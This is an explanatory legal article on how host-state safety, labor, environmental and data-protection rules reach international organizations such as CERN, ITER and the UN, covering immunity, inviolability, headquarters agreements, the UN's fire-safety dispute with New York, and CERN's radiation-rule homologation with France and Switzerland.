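# How host-state safety, environmental, labor and data-protection law applies inside international organizations

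## What an international organization is and how it is shielded from national law

An international organization is a body that states create by treaty, with its own legal personality and internal rules. Examples are CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the Franco-Swiss border near Geneva; ITER, the fusion research project in southern France; and the European Patent Organisation, which has its headquarters in Munich. All three employ people, hold personal data and construct buildings, and CERN and ITER also work with radiation. At an ordinary company, any of these activities could lead to an inspection. But the host state, meaning the state where an organization has its seat or a site, has usually promised by treaty that its officials will not enter the organization's premises without permission and that its courts will not hear cases against it.

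That promise also matters for a proposed treaty-created AI developer, an international organization that would itself train advanced AI models. If its founders copied the clauses that protect CERN, the authorities that enforce safety, privacy and AI rules in private companies could not enter its premises or take it to court without its consent.

### A body that no single member controls

*The Jurisdictional Immunities of International Organisations and Their Officials* (Wickremasinghe, 2003) uses a three-part test for what counts as an international organization, proposed by the legal scholars Schermers and Blokker. States must have established the body, usually by treaty; it must have at least one organ with a will of its own; and it must exist under international law. A charity with branches in thirty countries fails the test because private people founded it under some country's law. A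 yearly meeting of ministers also fails if it can decide only what each minister separately accepts.

CERN shows "a will of its own" when its governing Council adopts a policy that some members, possibly including the host states, voted against. This can happen because CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote and requires only a simple majority for most decisions. The Council appoints a Director-General to run the laboratory. The staff may not "seek or receive instructions from any government", and the members undertake not to influence them. The Convention keeps CERN's powers narrow by limiting it to fundamental research and related work, ruling out work for military requirements, and requiring it to make its results generally available.

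Wickremasinghe describes the result as collective control by the members combined with independence from any one of them. The host state is the member best placed to disrupt this arrangement. An organization has no territory, so its buildings and bank accounts are always within some state's reach, and its officials are always some state's nationals. In the CERN Bulletin's interview *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities* (2007), CERN's legal counsel, Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, said that without protection a state could choose which of CERN's recruits received work permits and could tax CERN's income, which consists of the other members' contributions.

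The reasoning is strongest for taxes and permits, where a host could gain at its partners' expense. It is weaker for a fire code or radiation dose limit that the host applies to every laboratory in its territory, though an overcautious inspector could still halt an experiment that many other governments had paid for.

### What a headquarters agreement does

CERN's founding treaty left most of this to later negotiation. Article IX provides for separate agreements with each member on such privileges and immunities, "if any", as the parties think necessary for CERN's functions. CERN must also settle its "special relations" with the states that host its laboratories.

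A headquarters agreement is a treaty that fixes an organization's legal status in the host state. CERN has two, one with Switzerland from 1955 and one with France from 1965, which the parties revised in 1972. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne* (1955) has only 31 articles. Besides the immunities, it contains terms that protect Switzerland, which bears no international responsibility for what CERN does on its territory and keeps the right to take precautions for its own security. Either side can bring a disagreement about the agreement to a three-member tribunal. Either side can also ask for revision and, if the talks fail, end the agreement on two years' notice.

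CERN relies on a later treaty, the *Protocol on the privileges and immunities of the European Organization* (2004), for work in its other member states. Switzerland and France had not joined it when Gröniger-Voss gave the interview, because their own agreements remained in force. If the Protocol conflicts with a site agreement, the site agreement prevails. The Protocol is still useful for comparison because its drafters had half a century of experience with the older wording.

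The amount of protection varies between organizations. *The Legal Environment*, a survey from the 1980s, traces organizations' status overwhelmingly to treaties and notes that some headquarters agreements give the organization itself no immunity from jurisdiction. National courts can still read a broad immunity clause narrowly. In 1982 Italy's Court of Cassation ruled on a lease of offices by the Food and Agriculture Organization, a UN agency in Rome, although the agency's headquarters agreement granted it unqualified immunity. The court reasoned that the agency had no more immunity than a foreign state and that renting offices was an ordinary commercial act. The agency's governing bodies protested, and Italy's representative replied that the court would keep to its doctrine. Anyone drafting an immunity clause therefore needs to know how the host state's courts have interpreted earlier ones.

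### The protections one by one

*Immunity from jurisdiction* means that nobody can sue or prosecute the organization in a national court unless it waives the protection. A supplier with an unpaid invoice, for example, cannot take CERN to a Geneva court and must go to arbitrators whom the two sides appoint. The United Nations' own convention (1946) set the pattern by giving the UN immunity from "every form of legal process" except where the UN has expressly waived its immunity in a particular case. The 1947 convention for the UN's specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization, repeats the formula almost word for word. Founders of later organizations have often used the two conventions as models, according to *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988), a reprint with commentary by the Union of International Associations.

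*Immunity from execution* protects an organization's property. Even if a creditor obtained a judgment against the UN, a bailiff could not seize its bank account. CERN's agreement with Switzerland bars search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference by a public authority with its property, wherever the property is and whoever holds it. Under the specialized agencies' convention, an agency may agree to be sued, but that waiver never extends to execution, so a claimant can win and still depend on the agency's willingness to pay.

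*Inviolability* keeps national officials off an organization's premises and away from its archives. A Swiss police officer needs the express consent of CERN's Director-General, or of an authorized representative, to enter CERN. In letters of 1973, Switzerland and CERN agreed that this rule covers enclosed land, premises and underground installations (Swiss Federal Council, 1974). The rule on archives covers every document that CERN owns or holds, which may be a bigger obstacle than the rule on entry for a regulator who works mainly from records. The 2004 Protocol treats consent to entry as given in a fire or similar disaster when there is no time to ask, but the 1955 Swiss agreement has no such provision.

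*Waiver* is the organization's decision to give up an immunity in a particular case. If a Swiss prosecutor wanted to charge a CERN official over something done at work, the Director-General could lift the official's immunity and let the case proceed. Under the treaties, the Director-General must do so if he or she judges that the immunity obstructs justice and that lifting it would not harm CERN's interests. CERN's agreement with the Swiss Federal Council contains no matching duty for CERN's own immunity, which only the CERN Council or its delegate can waive.

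*Internal law* is the body of rules that an organization makes for itself. For example, CERN's staff rules govern its relations with its employees, who bring their claims to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization. In the slides *CERN*, Gröniger-Voss (2007) explained that separate labor rules let the laboratory recruit the best people from all its members. The slides also state that national safety procedures have "no direct applicability" at CERN, but that it respects the host states' standards in practice. This is the view of CERN's own lawyer, and lawyers elsewhere dispute how far national law is excluded from international organizations. Wickremasinghe adds that internal law tends to cover only an organization's institutional needs and relies on some state's legal system for everything else.

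Organizations have duties in return for these protections. CERN must cooperate with the Swiss authorities to help the administration of justice, secure respect for police regulations and prevent abuse of its privileges. The 2004 Protocol adds public health, safety at work and the environment to this list. An organization that cannot be sued must also offer another way to resolve private disputes, and governments have been pressing this point. According to *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2025), Malaysia's delegation called immunity crucial to the work of organizations but insisted that it must not obstruct access to justice.

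August Reinisch wrote that report for the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law. According to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026), the Commission adopted his draft guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026. *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, by the drafting committee's chair, Fife (2026), describes the guidelines as a compromise in which states are to respect immunity, while organizations are to "endeavour" to settle their disputes with private parties and to provide suitable means, such as arbitration or an administrative tribunal. The committee rejected a firmer duty to settle because it did not want to promise a result.

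These remedies suit an employee or a supplier but do little for safety inspectors or data-protection authorities, which are part of a state and have no private claim to bring. They have to go through their government, which can use the tribunal provided for in the Swiss agreement or, under the specialized agencies' convention, accuse an agency of abusing its privileges. If consultations fail to settle an accusation of abuse, it goes to the International Court of Justice. If the Court finds abuse, the affected state may withhold the privilege in question.

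### Whether a rule applies, who may check, and who may punish

To call an organization "immune" leaves open three matters that people tend to run together:

1. Does the national rule apply to the organization?
2. May a national official check whether the organization complies?
3. May a national court impose a sanction if it does not?

For CERN's Swiss site, the article on inviolability deals with the second and the article on immunity with the third. Neither mentions the first.

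Switzerland could hold that its limit on workers' radiation doses applies at CERN and still have no right to send an inspector without consent, and no court that could fine the laboratory. Conversely, an organization might let inspectors in, answer their questions and correct what they find, while maintaining that it follows its own limit and is not bound by the national one. The inspections would look much the same in both cases, but if the two sides disagreed, the state could point to a legal obligation only in the first.

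Road traffic is a simple case in which all three answers are yes, at least for individuals. CERN's *Privileges and immunities*, a guidance page for its personnel, says that national traffic laws apply to everyone regardless of grade and that personnel must pay their speeding fines. The 2004 Protocol gives officials no immunity for motor vehicle offenses and allows third parties to sue CERN itself over accidents involving its vehicles.

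### The people on the site

Inviolability covers the premises, while immunity covers particular people and bodies, so two people working side by side in the same tunnel can have quite different legal positions.

CERN's own staff have immunity for their official acts, including what they say and write in their official roles, but not for their private lives. Wickremasinghe regards this immunity as really belonging to the organization, since a court that could try officials for their official acts could control the organization through them. The Director-General and the most senior officials have the wider privileges that Switzerland grants to the top ranks of other international organizations.

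Most people who do research at CERN have another employer. CERN (2017) counted about 3,200 employed personnel and about 13,000 associated personnel, mostly scientists, engineers and technicians attached to a home institution. Gröniger-Voss explains that the home institutes employ and pay the visiting scientists. These scientists share the staff's exemption from immigration and work-permit restrictions. But a seconded physicist with a grievance about pay has a contract with a university, which does not share CERN's immunity. It is less clear whether visiting scientists have immunity for official acts. The Swiss agreement grants it to "officials and experts" without defining either term. The 2004 Protocol grants it to the "members of personnel" as defined in CERN's Staff Rules, so CERN's internal law determines who is covered.

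Visitors have the least protection, except for delegates of member states, who have immunity for their official acts while they attend meetings. Someone on a guided tour has no immunity, and the inviolability of the premises protects them only incidentally, because the police need permission to enter. The 2004 Protocol forbids CERN to let its buildings serve as a refuge for wanted persons. According to a French Senate report, the authorities of each host state have jurisdiction over the part of the site on their own side of the border, and police interventions are the main exception.

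Contractors' workers guard, clean, build and maintain the CERN site. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Message portant approbation des accords conclus avec la France et le CERN* (2012), their employers are subject to ordinary national law and do not benefit from the headquarters agreements. The Council asked parliament to approve two agreements, signed in October 2010, for firms whose contracts cover both the Swiss and the French parts of the site. Under these agreements, the law of the country where most of the work is likely to take place governs the whole contract on a fixed list of subjects, including minimum pay, working hours and safety. Labor inspectors from both countries may carry out checks across the entire site in cooperation with CERN, which keeps its own immunities. If a contractor breaks the rules, the country whose law governs the contract prosecutes, whichever side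 of the border the offense occurred on.

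## How to find out which national rules apply at a site

A lawyer has to piece together the national rules that apply at an international organization's site from treaties, side letters, the organization's internal law and the host state's statutes, because no single document lists them. It makes sense to start with the treaty that created the organization and finish with ordinary national law, because the treaties determine how far the other texts apply.

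### What to look for in each text

The founding treaty may require the organization to obey certain national laws, as Article 14 of ITER's does for nuclear safety and several other fields. It also matters whether the host state is a party to the treaty. ITER's reactor is in France, but the European party to its treaty is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, and not France. According to Grammatico-Vidal's *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation*, French courts ignore immunities that have not properly entered French law, and it was doubtful whether Euratom's signature was enough. France and ITER therefore concluded a headquarters agreement, which took effect in April 2008 after the French parliament approved it.

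The next document to read is the agreement on privileges and immunities, if it is separate. It mainly determines who may check compliance and who may punish violations, so the parts to look for are the exceptions to immunity and the conditions for waiver. It may not cover whether national law applies. For example, the UN's 1946 convention makes UN premises inviolable but does not specify how the UN is to exercise its control over them, according to the UN Secretariat's study of UN practice (United Nations, 1967). The headquarters agreement specifies this for the New York site.

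A headquarters agreement often has an article on "law and authority" or "control" over the premises, and small differences in its wording can matter. Dikker Hupkes (2009), in *Protection and Effective Functioning of International Organizations*, compares two Dutch agreements that are otherwise almost identical. Dutch laws that conflict with the organization's own rules are not "enforceable" on the premises of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, while at the Special Tribunal for Lebanon they are inapplicable. Read literally, the Court's agreement leaves the Dutch law in place and only stops officials from enforcing it. Dikker Hupkes thinks the drafters meant the same thing in both cases, since a later paragraph of the Court's article also speaks of inapplicable laws, but careful drafting would make this explicit.

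An organization's duty to cooperate with its host state can also be mistaken for permission for inspectors to enter. In a 1990 agreement with the Netherlands, the International Organization for Migration promised to help ensure observance of national rules on inflammable material, public health and labor inspection. Another article makes the inviolability of its premises "subject to" that promise. Dikker Hupkes concludes that this wording does not permit inspectors to enter. The duty is strong, but an organization that breaches it keeps its inviolability.

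The headquarters agreement or an annex should also define the site, whose legal boundary can run through the inside of a building. In 1966 the UN and the United States added an office building on First Avenue to the UN's headquarters district, but left out the parts of the street floor and basement that a savings and loan association and a delicatessen were renting. Those parts would join the district only when the UN moved its own offices into them.

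Special protocols, annexes and exchanges of letters come after the main agreements. They are easy to miss and often contain the practical arrangements for inspections. In July 1949, during construction of the UN headquarters, the Secretary-General offered city officials general consent to enter and check that the builders were taking the safety precautions that local law required. The offer was temporary and covered only the areas that the UN did not yet occupy. Anyone relying on such a letter has to find out which area it covers and whether it is still in force.

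These treaties determine how an organization's internal law affects national law. The reader needs to know whether the organization had the power to make a given rule, and whether the rule replaces national law or adds to it. The International Criminal Court must promptly inform the Dutch authorities when it adopts rules for its premises, so the host ministry may have them on file.

The last step is to check the national law itself, because even where a treaty makes a statute applicable, the statute has to cover the activity in question. ITER is a basic nuclear installation, the French legal category for nuclear facilities that need a state license. Grammatico-Vidal notes that two earlier fusion machines, JET in England and Tore Supra in France, came under industrial environmental law instead. The reason may be that the radioactivity at such machines stays below the threshold for the nuclear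 category.

### When no text gives the answer

After all this reading, it will still be unclear whether some rules apply. For example, a host state might pass a new law on storing dangerous chemicals when the headquarters agreement has no article on applicable law and the organization has no rule of its own. Lawyers disagree about whether such a law applies by default.

On what can be called the treaty-only view, the new law does not bind the organization. Grammatico-Vidal, who was head legal adviser at the French agency supporting ITER, takes this view, writing that ITER applies its founding treaty and general international law. It does not apply French law "except where that has been expressly provided for in its founding treaty", or where ITER has accepted a contract clause that applies it.

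The best argument for this view is that the members are equal. If the host could legislate for the organization, one member would be setting rules for a body that all of them own, even if it never sent an inspector. ITER's treaty offers some support, because its members would hardly have needed to accept French nuclear safety law if it had applied anyway. UN practice also supports this view. According to the United Nations (1967) study, UN commercial contracts have rarely named a national law, and a separate body of international administrative law governs UN employment contracts. In a 1958 dispute between a company and UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the arbitrator Henri Batiffol held that the case came under international law and not under any national legal system. But Batiffol was deciding whether an arbitration clause was valid, which is a different question from whether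 a safety code binds the owner of a building.

The rival position, the territorial view, is that the law on chemicals applies from the day it comes into force and immunity only blocks its enforcement. Dikker Hupkes states it most fully, drawing on the legal scholar Muller (1995) and several older writers. On this view, an organization's premises remain part of the host state's territory, and the host's laws apply there in full unless an agreement limits them. Dikker Hupkes compares inviolability to a blanket spread over the land, with the host's territory and law still underneath. If a protester climbs the fence and vandalizes the building, the Dutch police may arrest that person for it back on the street, which makes sense only if Dutch criminal law applied inside the fence. Similarly, diplomats must respect local law even though the police may not enter their embassy.

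Kuner (2020) makes the same point in *The GDPR and International Organizations*, drawing on diplomatic law, where immunity is a procedural bar to enforcement but does not remove legal liability. In December 2008, for example, contractors remodeling Namibia's mission to the UN in New York brought down a wall and did almost $400,000 of damage to the house next door. NYN Media's *Which NYC Buildings Aren't Beholden to City Inspectors?* (2014) recounts that the neighbor's insurer sued and Namibia pleaded immunity. The courts found that an exception applied, reasoning that the alleged failure to protect the wall breached a duty that the city's building code imposed on the mission. The case is only an analogy for an international organization, because the mission belongs to a state and American legislation contains exceptions to state immunity. Still, the courts treated the building code as binding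 on the owner even though the city could not force it to pay fines.

The two views are closer in practice than they sound. Under both, the treaty text can prevail and officials need consent to enter. Grammatico-Vidal also accepts that immunities do not depend on location, so workers on the site who lack ITER's status remain under ordinary French law. Muller found that most of the rules organizations made that conflicted with host law displaced only its supervision and enforcement and left its content unchanged.

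The difference matters most when immunity is not an obstacle. If an organization agrees to arbitration after a chemical fire, the arbitrators can ask directly, under the territorial view, whether it broke the host state's storage law. Under the treaty-only view, they must first find a text that made the law binding on the organization. So must the host government if it wants to complain of a breach through diplomatic channels.

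The territorial view is stronger for buildings, dangerous materials and harm to neighbors, because a state's responsibility for its territory is most obvious there. The treaty-only view is more convincing for an organization's internal affairs, such as the terms of staff employment. CERN takes a position between the two, accepting that national law fills gaps in its own rules. Dikker Hupkes takes the territorial view further and argues that an organization's rules can override host law only if its agreement expressly grants that power, but he concedes that he knows of no formal dispute that has tested this.

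The International Law Commission has not settled the matter. A United Nations outline of the Commission's project on organizations' disputes covers how to resolve those disputes given the organizations' immunities. The draft guidelines that came out of Reinisch's work also deal with procedure, so arbitrators would still have to decide whether the host's safety law bound the organization. Kuner complains that scholars, states and courts have paid too little attention to what law applies to organizations' operations. Founders of a new organization would be unwise to rely on either school's default rule.

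### What the UN agreed with the United States

Section 7 of the headquarters agreement that the UN and the United States signed on 26 June 1947 puts the headquarters district under the UN's "control and authority". Federal, state and local law still applies there unless the agreement or the 1946 convention provides otherwise. American courts have jurisdiction over what people do in the district, subject to the same exceptions.

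Section 8 lets the UN make regulations for the district to create the conditions it needs for its work. Where an American law conflicts with one of these regulations, the conflicting part of the law does not apply there. If the UN and the United States disagree about whether a regulation is valid or whether a law conflicts with it, they use the agreement's procedure for settling disputes, and the regulation applies until the dispute is settled.

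The last sentence of section 8 preserves "the reasonable application of fire protection regulations" by the American authorities. The American negotiators asked for this, as the Secretary-General told the General Assembly (United Nations, 1947). The city's fire rules can therefore bind the UN even when they conflict with a UN regulation. But the sentence limits only the UN's power to override local law. Section 9 governs entry to the district and requires the Secretary-General's consent before American officials perform any duties there, with no exception for fire inspectors.

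Not all later agreements keep the fire exception. The International Criminal Court's agreement follows the pattern of sections 7 and 8, including the provision that the Court's rule prevails while a dispute is pending, but its article on law and authority doesn't mention fire. Dikker Hupkes points out that the agreement doesn't protect any minimum of Dutch law from being set aside, which could cause difficulties over fire protection and safety at work. The agreements of two other organizations in The Hague, the Permanent Court of Arbitration and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, do have fire clauses.

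The UN used its power sparingly at first, making only three regulations by 1967, all in 1951 and 1952. One limited the UN's social security obligations to its staff to those under its own system. Another let the Secretary-General decide what professional qualifications were necessary for work in the district, so a nurse qualified abroad did not need a New York license. The third gave the Secretary-General control over the opening hours of shops and services.

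In 1951 New York's liquor authority asked the state's attorney general whether its law on alcoholic drinks covered the UN's conference and assembly buildings. The attorney general replied that the district remained under the state's political jurisdiction, but that the liquor law was not applicable against the UN because applying it would interfere with the UN's functions. This went further than section 8 required. The UN's only regulation at the time was on social security, so the state law did not conflict with any UN rule on alcohol. The opinion gives the treaty-only view some support, even though the agreement's wording favors the territorial view.

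The UN generally refused local safety inspections and undertook to meet the standards itself. According to the Secretariat's study, it refused inspections of fire alarms, elevators and escalators, particularly when the authorities claimed a right to come at any time. UN maintenance and security staff did the checks instead, for example on new smoke detectors in 1963. In a few cases, the UN allowed local inspections of equipment it could not test, such as a window-washing machine. According to the study, this arrangement fully met the substance of the safety requirements.

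### The dispute over fire safety

In late 2006 the New York fire department asked the UN how fire trucks could get onto the site in an emergency, and UN lawyers objected that the city had no legal right to the information. *U.N. Dealings With FDNY 'Unacceptable'* (Avni 2007) reports that the two sides resolved this and that the UN then allowed an inspection, the first since the building went up in 1952. The inspectors found 866 fire and safety violations, which the city issued on 22 January 2007.

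Repairs went slowly, and in July the UN had still not activated a direct alarm link to the fire department. The UN's head of management blamed legal and procurement problems. One UN official, speaking anonymously to Avni, asked whether anyone expected the fire brigade of Fiji to come to the rescue, and said staff safety should come before such legal issues.

That October Mayor Michael Bloomberg threatened to stop public school visits to the UN unless it met a series of deadlines early in 2008. The UN replied on 5 November that it had already dealt with 40 percent of the violations (Insurance Journal, 2007). The city suspended the visits on 8 September 2008. UN officials said they had spent at least $3 million on the city's demands, according to The New York Sun's *City Halts Public School Visits to U.N. Over Safety*, and expected the money to be wasted once a planned $1.9 billion renovation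 began. The city accepted that the UN had corrected many of the violations. But it complained, according to Fox News' *United Nations Building Deemed Unsafe for School Field Trips*, that the UN had put off the most serious work, including fire walls in two basement levels where a fire could spread along nearly the whole length of the headquarters.

The two sides reached an agreement. By 2014 the fire department was visiting every month and had held drills with the UN, and alarms at the UN went straight to the department. Previously the UN had sent someone to see what had set off the alarm before calling for help. These details come from NYN Media's interview with a city official, who was describing the city's own success. NYN Media credits the mayor's threat, but the city had to carry out the threat, and the UN was about to renovate the building anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the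 school visits contributed.

Under sections 7 and 8, local fire rules applied at the UN, but the city had no right to enter and no way to compel repairs. It could not rely on direct enforcement (an order, inspection, fine or judgment aimed at the organization itself), so it turned to indirect enforcement (pressure through the people and bodies that an organization deals with). Newspapers at the time often gave the wrong impression of the law. The New York Sun's *Officials*, for example, counted the UN's buildings among more than 800 that were outside the city's fire code and its inspections.

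Kuner calls this "soft enforcement" and considers it harder for an organization to resist, because immunity protects it from court orders but cannot make a partner work with it. Organizations also worry that someone will later treat giving in as a waiver of their immunity. The 1947 drafters could have avoided much of this argument by adding a sentence that let fire inspectors enter by appointment and stated that their visits waived no immunity.

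### Four techniques

Founders and host states have dealt with national law in four ways:

1. They can exclude national law on a subject and put the organization's own rule in its place, as the UN did with social security in New York.
2. The organization can write its own rules and have the host recognize them as equivalent, as CERN does through homologation, the written recognition by the French and Swiss authorities that a CERN rule gives guarantees equivalent to their own regulations.
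3. The founding treaty can submit the organization to host law in named fields, as ITER's does for French nuclear safety law.
4. The founders can use a national legal form, as the states behind the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, did when they set it up as a German limited-liability company.

An organization can use different techniques for different subjects. The UN replaced American social security law with its own system under the same agreement that kept the city's fire rules in force.

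## Radiation safety at CERN under its own rules

When a particle beam at CERN hits a target or part of the accelerator, some radiation escapes through the shielding. This radiation ends when the machine stops, but the beam also makes nearby equipment radioactive, and people later have to repair, move or dispose of it. Hospitals and nuclear plants in France and Switzerland handle such risks under national regulations, while CERN uses its own rules, which it submits to the French and Swiss authorities for homologation. This procedure comes from the *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010), a treaty that the two states and CERN signed on 15 November 2010. It came into force on 16 September 2011.

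### One machine under two sets of rules

CERN used to have separate radiation agreements with its two host states. With France it had a 1972 convention on radiation protection and a 2000 convention on the safety of two accelerators. These were the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometer ring that crosses the border, and the older Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS), which feeds it. With Switzerland it had a 1993 agreement on radiation protection. The same activity therefore came under a different framework on each side of the border, as CERN's *Radiation protection and radiation safety*, a November 2010 Bulletin article, explains. CERN (2010) argued, in a paper asking its Council to approve a new agreement, that its facilities are technically a single entity and need a single set of rules.

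Roy (2007), who worked in the safety unit of CERN's accelerator department, described how the LHC went through the French side of the old system. CERN wrote an 832-page safety report and 135 pages of operating rules. The French authority, then called ASN, passed the safety documents to its technical experts at the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN). The review took more than two years, with regular meetings in Paris or at CERN and some 300 pages of faxes. IRSN made no formal recommendations, which Roy called a first. The Swiss authorities received information and followed the process closely, but they were not a party to the convention.

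Roy insisted that CERN and France were equal partners under the convention rather than operator and regulator, but conceded that the convention's wording suggested otherwise. Roy also complained that people still asked too often about the requirements for a basic nuclear installation, although the LHC was not one. Roy believed that an international organization should never waive its rights by agreeing to follow a national licensing scheme.

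CERN and ASN described the old legal position differently. Roy's slides state that national laws are "not applicable" at CERN, while ASN wrote in *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) that before the new agreement "two national legal systems were applicable". This is again the disagreement between the treaty-only and territorial views. It matters less under the 2010 agreement, because national regulations are now the standard by which the authorities judge CERN's rules. France could complain that CERN had broken the agreement without first showing that French law applied on the site. Today ASNR describes CERN as "not directly subject to Swiss or French regulations" but obliged to implement international best practice.

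The negotiations took about 18 months. Because the subject was so technical, ASN and the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health (FOPH) represented their governments. France also submitted the draft to the European Commission, as the Euratom treaty requires, and the CERN Council had to approve it by a two-thirds majority. The agreement covers both radiation protection and the safety of installations across the whole site, including installations not yet built. CERN remains primarily responsible for operating them safely.

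### How CERN makes a rule and the states check it

A truck carrying an old magnet from one CERN site to another may have to use public roads in two countries. The agreement requires CERN to write a rule for such journeys.

CERN's own specialists draft the rule. In *Mise en œuvre, au CERN, de la directive européenne sur la radioprotection*, Forkel-Wirth, Algoet and colleagues (2016) call this a privilege, exercised within limits set by European directives and the host states' regulations. For road transport, the limits come from the European agreement on dangerous goods (ADR). The French and Swiss authorities must grant CERN the dispensations that ADR allows, to suit its operations and unusual equipment, and the rule has to include them. According to *Ionising radiation*, a chapter of CERN's environment report for 2023 and 2024, the collaboration has already produced an original way of classifying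 CERN's radioactive loads to comply with ADR.

CERN then presents the rule at a tripartite meeting, where ASNR and the FOPH represent their governments and CERN's safety unit represents the laboratory. The parties meet at least twice a year, and any of them can call a meeting. CERN acts as secretary and drafts the minutes, which become the formal record of decisions once all three parties approve them. The authorities and their technical advisers read safety documents, such as the file on a new accelerator, in detail before the meeting.

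The next step is homologation, in which the authorities must recognize in writing that the rule gives guarantees "equivalent to those which would result from the application of their own national regulations". The quotation is from the English draft that went to the CERN Council. That draft calls the step "certification", but the parties signed the agreement only in French, which uses the term *homologation*.

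The test compares guarantees, so CERN's rule can use a different method from the national regulations if it protects people equally well. In this comparison, the authorities must take account of CERN's operating requirements and the protection of its interests. CERN can use this requirement to argue against a national practice that would delay an experiment for little gain in safety. The requirement also makes the test less strict than it first appears, because the agreement does not specify how much weight CERN's needs should have. Two authorities apply the test to the same rule, so CERN probably has to satisfy the stricter requirement where the French and Swiss ones differ.

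Once the rule is in use, the authorities can visit the site to check whether CERN follows it. Each year they jointly propose dates and themes, which all three parties then agree on at a tripartite meeting. They can bring outside experts and organize extra visits "if circumstances so dictate". One of the two joint visits in 2023 covered transport, and ASN's *Super synchrotron à protons (SPS)* records that both visits found satisfactory practices. According to Roy, inspectors on the earlier French visits compared what they saw with CERN's own safety report and operating rules. If that is still the practice, a weakness that the authorities overlook at homologation may go unnoticed during visits too.

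After every visit, the authorities write a follow-up letter, which can contain observations and requests. CERN must respond to these, but it does not have to do what the authorities ask, and the agreement sets no deadline for the reply. The agreement also does not settle whether CERN may apply a rule that the authorities have refused to recognize at the homologation stage.

The authorities report significant changes in national law at the same meetings, and CERN must seek homologation for any substantial amendment to its own rules. When Forkel-Wirth and colleagues gave their presentation in 2016, Switzerland was revising the levels of radioactivity that decide whether material still needs radiation controls. The level for cobalt-60 was due to fall from 1 becquerel per gram to 0.1, and for manganese-54 from 10 to 0.1, while the level for iron-55 was due to rise from 30 to 1,000. CERN removes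 large amounts of metal from its tunnels during shutdowns, and these levels affect how much of it becomes radioactive waste. Its specialists were preparing software and more sensitive measurements for the new levels. The host states have also approved a quicker clearance method that CERN developed for parts unlikely to have become radioactive.

### Who decides what

Homologation applies to CERN's rules and to most of its safety documents, including the safety file for each installation, the waste study and the emergency plan. For a new installation, CERN has to provide an impact study and a preliminary safety file at the design stage, a fuller file before it starts operating, and a final one afterwards. For other matters the agreement divides the powers differently:

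| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Moving radioactive material within the site | CERN alone |
| Road transport between CERN's sites | CERN writes a rule within ADR, and the authorities homologate it |
| Import and export of radioactive material | The national authorities issue permits under their own law |
| CERN's personal dosimetry service | The authorities accredit it |
| Methods for estimating doses to staff and the public | CERN proposes them, and the authorities approve them |
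| Disposal routes for radioactive waste | CERN proposes them, and all three parties approve them |
| Significant events | CERN reports them at once and refers to the INES scale |

CERN has the most freedom over radioactive material that stays on its own site. France and Switzerland have more power once a shipment or waste container leaves or enters the site, or radiation reaches the neighbors. National law applies directly in some of these cases. For example, French and Swiss authorities issue import permits under their own legislation, although each must take the other's permits into account.

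The dosimetry service measures the external radiation dose of everyone on the site who is likely to receive one. CERN periodically sends the individual results to both host states for their national registers. The authorities can therefore track workers' doses without visiting the site, and their power to accredit the service gives them some control over the quality of the measurements.

The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), created by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, gives CERN and the authorities a common scale of severity, so they do not have to argue after each incident about how to describe it. They agree in advance, at a tripartite meeting, on how incidents will be reported and classified.

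CERN may depend on its host states most for radioactive waste, which they dispose of through their national systems. In its waste study, CERN has to share the waste fairly between the two countries by quantity, radioactivity and toxicity, while looking for the routes with the greatest technical and economic advantages. According to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), its waste service received 844 cubic meters of radioactive waste from the accelerators and experiments that year, the most since 2019, and eliminated 638. At the end of the year it had 5,192 cubic meters in storage. Shipments during the year included 15 cubic meters of metal waste to France and 0.45 cubic meters of used targets to Switzerland. If either state withheld its approval for a disposal route, the waste would stay at CERN, which gives the states some leverage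 that does not depend on entering the site.

### Asking CERN to stop, and settling disputes

Article 10 of the agreement preserves each government's right, under CERN's status agreements with the two countries, to take appropriate measures for its own security. These "may include requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities", but the article does not oblige CERN to comply with such a request.

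A serious radiation leak would probably count as a matter of "security", though the word could seem too narrow to cover one. When CERN explained the agreement to its Council, it presented its radiation agreements as a way to avoid harm to the hosts' security. This reading would not cover a late safety document. CERN would also find it hard to refuse a request in an emergency, since both hosts have seats on its Council and it needs their permits and disposal routes to keep operating.

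Article 12 covers disputes over the agreement's meaning or application, such as whether an authority was right to refuse homologation. The parties must first try to settle the dispute amicably. If they fail, it goes to the President of the CERN Council, who can try to broker a settlement or refer the dispute to the Council. As a last resort, a single arbitrator decides it under the Permanent Court of Arbitration's rules for disputes between states and international organizations.

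The middle stage seems to favor CERN because its own governing body would consider the complaint, although the two host states that would be complaining are members of that body, and either can go to arbitration if still dissatisfied. A more practical weakness is that Article 12 sets no deadlines and, unlike the UN's headquarters agreement, doesn't say what applies while a dispute is pending, so it is unclear whether a disputed facility could keep running. Any party can also leave the CERN agreement on three years' notice.

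### What the measurements and visits have found

CERN adds very little to the radiation its neighbors already receive. In 2024 no member of the public living near the laboratory received more than 0.01 millisievert (mSv) from it, according to CERN. Natural radiation gives people about 3 mSv a year. The host states limit the public's exposure from all regulated sources to 1 mSv a year, and CERN's own limit is stricter. Forkel-Wirth and colleagues reported in 2016 that it was 0.3 mSv a year and that CERN used 0.01 mSv for planning. CERN's current goal is to stay below 0.02 mSv a year until 2030, even as its physics program expands.

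CERN supplies most of the evidence for these figures itself. It had 131 environmental monitoring stations in 2024, 35 of them for stray radiation, and it sends the authorities a report every quarter. ASNR and the FOPH also place their own instruments on the site and outside the fence. These are an important check because they keep measuring between the authorities' visits.

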